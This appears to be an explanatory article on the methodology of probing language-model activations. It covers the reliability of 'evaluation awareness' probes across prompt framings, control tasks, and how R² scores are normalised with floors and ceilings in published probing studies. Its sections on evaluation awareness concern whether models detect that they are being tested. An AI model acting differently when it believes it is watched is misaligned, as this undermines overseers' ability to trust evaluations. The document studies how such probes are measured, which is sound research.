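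The distance of an AUROC from 0.5 isn't an established unit of awareness. If the readings in both classes are normal with the same SD, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the gap between the two averages in SDs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Going from an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 widens the gap by about 0.38 SD, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 widens it by about 0.62. A power law in one of these units would not be a power law in the other. But switching units leaves the models in the same order, so the claim that larger models score higher would survive.

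### A change of prompt can reverse the order

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël tested whether that order also holds when the wording changes. He wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary deployment, then paired each announcement with each description to make 36 pairs. He used the same tasks with both framings in each pair. The table shows three of the pairs, tested on four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same announcement, that human supervisors are monitoring the session. Each score is the distance of the best AUROC from 0.5.

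| Description of deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The smallest model has the lowest score in the first row and the highest in the last. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

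A correlation computed from four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the 400 scoring prompts in half and fitted the trend on each half. The slopes for the 36 pairs correlated at 0.78 between halves, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so a given pair of framings produces much the same trend on different scoring prompts. In two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, some pairs also gave strongly positive trends and others clearly negative ones, although 83 per cent of the OLMo-2 correlations were positive.

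The directions also depended on the framings. Directions built from the same framings around different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings averaged 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). Careful matching within pairs doesn't prevent this, since Noël's pairs contained identical tasks and the choice of framing still changed the direction. This weakens the argument in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) that matching its 16 pairs of prompts in style, length and topic makes its probe unlikely to capture unrelated features.

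### Why more prompts help when more items don't

Noël analysed these scores with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the examiner's choices. Suppose several teachers mark the same essays. If one teacher gives every pupil five extra marks, the ranking doesn't change, but if each teacher favours different pupils, the ranking depends on who does the marking. Having each teacher mark more essays won't fix this, but using more teachers will, because their preferences tend to average out.

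Here the models are the pupils, the prompt pairs are the teachers and the scoring items are the essays. The theory divides the variance of the scores into components. Let m be the variance between models, mp the variance from models responding differently to different prompts, mi the variance from models responding differently to different items, and r the remainder. With k prompt pairs and n sets of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

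m / (m + mp/k + mi/n + r/(kn)).

The reliability is 1 if the differences between average scores come entirely from the models, and close to 0 if they come almost entirely from other sources. With invented values of m = 1, mp = 9, mi = 1 and r = 4, the reliability for one prompt pair and one set of items is 1/15, or about 0.07. With 100 sets of items, it rises only to 0.10, because adding items doesn't reduce the 9 in the denominator. With 100 prompt pairs and one set of items, it is 0.47.

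In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance. A design with a single prompt pair had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. The conventional minimum is 0.80. Noël calculates that about nine prompt pairs would reach that level if the models really differed as much as their published scores suggest.

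Another of his statistics, Kendall's W, uses only the order of the scores. It is 1 if all 36 pairs rank the four models identically and near 0 if the rankings have almost nothing in common. It was 0.066, so a single-prompt design doesn't support claims that one of these four models has more evaluation awareness than another, let alone how much more.

Four models are very few for estimating a variance between models, and the percentages don't hold for other families. The models' share was 3.2 per cent in Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent in OLMo-2, although the interaction between model and prompt was still larger in both. Noël also wrote his framings to differ from each other, so they aren't a random sample of what researchers use.

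Noël's results don't refute the power law either. The 15 models behind it cover a much wider range of sizes than his Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between their scores and size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël corrected for the advantage of picking the best of many layers. He couldn't repeat the stronger checks on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Both studies describe a contrast set of 203 entries from the same line of earlier work, and they tested different models, so wording doesn't necessarily explain why Manek found a different trend. Noël limits his conclusion to the method of measurement and takes no position on whether models represent being tested.

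Less visible choices can matter as much as wording. In another analysis, Noël also varied details that the published descriptions don't specify, such as which layers to include and which tokens to average over. These choices accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component. Chaudhary and colleagues had found a similar problem when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates (the markup that separates the turns of a conversation). The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

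### What else the direction can detect

Averaging over many prompts makes a score more reliable, but the score could still measure the wrong thing. The 400 scoring prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, in which the test items are multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests. Noël found that a classifier using only which words a prompt contained could separate the two kinds of item with an AUROC of 0.993. Almost any direction related to prompt format would therefore score well.

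Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a prompt's format or its purpose. She trained the probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then had another model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting the chat requests in formal academic language without changing their structure made almost no difference, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

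When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, it misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests and correctly classified all the conversational test items. She concludes that the probe had learned to detect context independently of format. But every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT request, and every evaluation prompt came from other datasets. The new probe could have learned what ShareGPT users tend to ask about, which rewriting preserves, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the first probe than for the new one.

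### Control tasks

A probe may score well even if the representation contributes little to the result. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places in a network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead compares them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as their materials.

Their remedy was the *control task*. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that the probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using any information about its role in the sentence. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. *Selectivity*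 is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 97 per cent of the real labels right and 92 per cent of the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorising words could explain most of its success.

Selectivity can itself mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.5 per cent of the random labels right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation. If a representation identifies each word clearly, a probe can easily look up any label attached to that word, so high accuracy on random labels could reflect the representation as well as the probe.

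The right control depends on the claim. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that detected only position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so this control tests whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures at the same position.

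Noël adapted the idea to directions that are differences between averages. He took Manek's contrast pairs, flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random, and averaged the results, which gives a direction with no systematic connection to evaluation. These random-sign directions still reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models, because the two classes of prompts differ in many ways and the score uses the best layer and ignores the sign. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore the wrong baseline for these scores. For the 0.5B model, the published distance from 0.5 was 0.211. The random-sign directions averaged 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with another, so the published figure exceeded theirs by either 0.063 or 0.005. The released code contains both formats and doesn't indicate which one produced the published figure.

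### Why an R² of 0.6 is not twice 0.3

R² has the same problems as AUROC, and because it is fixed at 0 for a constant guess and 1 for perfect prediction, its ratios look more reliable than they are. Suppose probes predict latitude with an R² of 0.3 in one model and 0.6 in another. The second probe explains twice as much of the variance, but other measures of the same predictions give different ratios.

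| Measure | R² = 0.3 | R² = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Correlation between prediction and truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Reduction in typical error | 16% | 37% | 2.25 |
| Information about latitude, in nats (if everything is normal) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 2.57 |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the latitudes. The last row gives −½ log(1 − R²).

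R² also depends on how varied the dataset is. If a probe is typically wrong by 3 degrees and the latitudes have an SD of 10 degrees, R² is 1 − 9/100 = 0.91. If the latitudes have an SD of only 4 degrees, the same model with the same errors gets an R² of 1 − 9/16 = 0.44.

R² also doesn't measure how large the latitude component of the activation is, because larger probe weights can make up for a smaller component. Calling something "twice as strongly represented" requires a definition of strength, and a doubled R² doesn't provide one.

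As part of an audit of 17 models, Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from each model's activations on their names. On held-out cities, R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and near zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. This is good evidence that the activations contain geographical information. For longitude, R² was 0.67 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.45 in Qwen2.5-72B, but it would be unwise to rank the models by these scores, because with so few cities, a handful of poor predictions can change R² considerably.

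Wu and colleagues think the problems they found with steering don't affect the geography result, because decoding a location doesn't involve intervening or selecting neurons. However, shuffling the coordinates can't show whether a probe relies on clues in the place names. For example, many places whose names start with "San" are in the Americas, and shuffling destroys that pattern too.

### Floors and ceilings

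Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing R² with two reference points. The *floor* is the best R² that a stated set of simple inputs can achieve, such as the spelling of a place name. The *ceiling* is the best R² that the model's full input can achieve. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

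*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geography, normalised its scores as 1 − (probe error / control error), where the control task used shuffled targets. For example, a probe error of 400 kilometres and a control error of 1,000 kilometres give a score of 0.6. The score is zero when the probe's error equals the error on shuffled targets. Garg's formula instead sets zero at the performance achieved with simple inputs, and it also allows for targets that cannot be predicted perfectly.

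He tested his method on small transformers that he trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one effect. Each study reports an estimate and a sampling variance σ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that is not in the transformer's input. The correct weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so the total weight depends on τ². For two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4, the total is 12.5 if τ² is 0 but only 3.25 if τ² is 0.4.

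Garg trained probes to predict the logarithm of the total weight. The floor is how well the sampling variances alone can predict this value. The ceiling is how well it can be predicted when the reported estimates are also used, since their scatter gives some indication of τ². Because he generated the data, he could calculate both exactly. He then tested the transformers on data with larger sampling variances than their training data.

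| Data | R² | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 |

Even a perfect use of the shifted data could reach an R² of only 0.47, and the transformers recovered about the same share of the available information as before the shift. R² alone makes the representation seem to have lost more than a third of its information about the total weight, because it doesn't account for the lower maximum.

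Headroom can shrink because the target depends less on the hidden variable, which raises the floor towards the ceiling. In this experiment, that happens when the sampling variances are large, because adding τ² to them then changes the weights less. Headroom can also shrink because the input carries less information about the hidden variable, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. The ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so most of the lost headroom came from noisier evidence about τ².

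The increase from 0.78 to 0.82 isn't evidence of improvement, because the shares varied between training runs with SDs of 0.06 and 0.08. The share can also stay stable while the model's predictions get much worse. The largest transformer's prediction error was 3 per cent above that of an ideal estimator that knew τ², but about twice the ideal on the shifted data, even though the information was still in its activations.

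### Four published claims

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known probing studies. For three of them the true ceiling is unknown, since predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge of the world, so he set it to 1. This can only lower a positive share. A better decoder might find more clues in the text, so his floors may be too low and the shares too high. He therefore treats the shares as approximate.

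Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents where places are and when things happened. Garg's baseline uses only short sequences of letters from each name, title or headline.

| Dataset | Floor | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
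| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The claim holds for the world and for the United States, where spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² but the probes recover most of the rest. It isn't supported for New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number and the 70B model's probe did no better than spelling alone, given the uncertainty in the floor. So a result that involves only decoding can still depend on a measurement choice, contrary to what Wu and colleagues suggest. We can't simply subtract Garg's world floor of 0.61 from their scores, because they trained on far fewer names, from which a decoder could learn much less about spelling.

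*Othello boards.* In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that a transformer trained only on lists of moves represents the state of the board. Garg's floor, which uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, gets 80 per cent of squares right. The ceiling here is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. A linear probe for black, white or empty got 74 per cent, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. A non-linear probe got 89 per cent, which is 45 per cent of the headroom.

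The result is much stronger when each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, as Nanda and colleagues had suggested. A linear probe for these labels got 99 per cent of squares right and recovered 92 per cent of the headroom. The claim that the model represents the board therefore holds, but for a linear probe it depends on labelling the discs from the mover's point of view.

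*Truth.* Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes trained on one kind of true and false statement work on other kinds. In datasets of comparisons such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-two", the wording alone predicts the label with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe's success within those datasets is weak evidence that it detects truth. Success on a different kind of statement is better evidence. After training on number comparisons, a classifier that used only the wording got 49 per cent of Spanish–English translations right, about the same as guessing, while the published probes got 97 per cent.

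Not every transfer worked. A probe trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations was 75 per cent accurate in Llama-2-13B and 37 per cent accurate in Llama-2-70B. Garg doesn't calculate shares for this test because the wording-only classifier scored 35 per cent, well below chance. The wording cues it had learned from the original statements led to wrong answers on the negated ones.

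Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent, and the difference was within the margin of error for all four attributes. But language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the text itself contained the information. We can't tell from these scores whether the model forms an internal representation of its users.

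A share is useless when the headroom is very small. For the user probe for age, the floor was about 0.98, which leaves headroom of 0.02, so misclassifying one more conversation in a hundred would reduce the share by 0.5.

### What a recovered share supports

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers has a meaningful zero and maximum, so we can say that one probe recovers twice as much as another. This ratio doesn't depend on the target's unit, so it is the same whether we measure latitude in degrees or radians. But replacing the target with its logarithm can change R², the floor and the ceiling by different amounts, so the ratio holds only for the chosen scale, such as linear or logarithmic.

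It also holds only for a particular floor. Garg tried a simpler floor for Othello that used only a square's position and the move number. Above that floor, the non-linear probe for black and white discs recovered 72 per cent of the headroom, compared with 45 per cent above the floor that also used who had placed each disc. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. Garg recommends that researchers choose the question before they see the probe's score, or report a series of floors.

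The share of headroom recovered also depends on the choice of ceiling. With the exact ceiling of 0.82, the meta-analysis transformers recovered 78 per cent. When Garg restricted both the probe and the ceiling to linear decoders, R² was 0.60 and the ceiling fell to 0.63, so the share rose to 95 per cent. The transformers had captured most of what a linear decoder could extract from the features he gave it, but a smaller share of what the data contained.

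A share below zero doesn't prove that the representation adds nothing to the simple inputs. Suppose the simple inputs explain half the variance of a target, and a model discards them but computes something independent that explains another 30 per cent. With a ceiling of 1, a probe on the activations has an R² of 0.3 and a share of (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.4. A probe given both the simple inputs and the activations has an R² of 0.8 and a share of 0.6. This method, *conditional probing*, measures what the activations add to the simple inputs. Garg used it to check the linear Othello probe for black and white discs. Adding the activations to the record of who placed each disc didn't improve accuracy, so discarded information didn't cause the low score in that case.

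Comparisons between variables are the hardest to support, because each variable has its own floor and ceiling. In the 7B model, R² is 0.79 for the dates of both historical figures and entertainment, but the share is 0.46 for historical figures and 0.75 for entertainment, because spelling predicts dates much better for historical figures. In the 70B model, the share is 0.86 for entertainment and 0.54 for headlines. This difference may not mean that the model represents the dates of films and songs better than the dates of news stories, because many headlines could have appeared in any of several years. If the best possible R² for headlines were 0.8 instead of 1, the share would be (0.75 − 0.45)/(0.8 − 0.45), or 0.86, the same as for entertainment.
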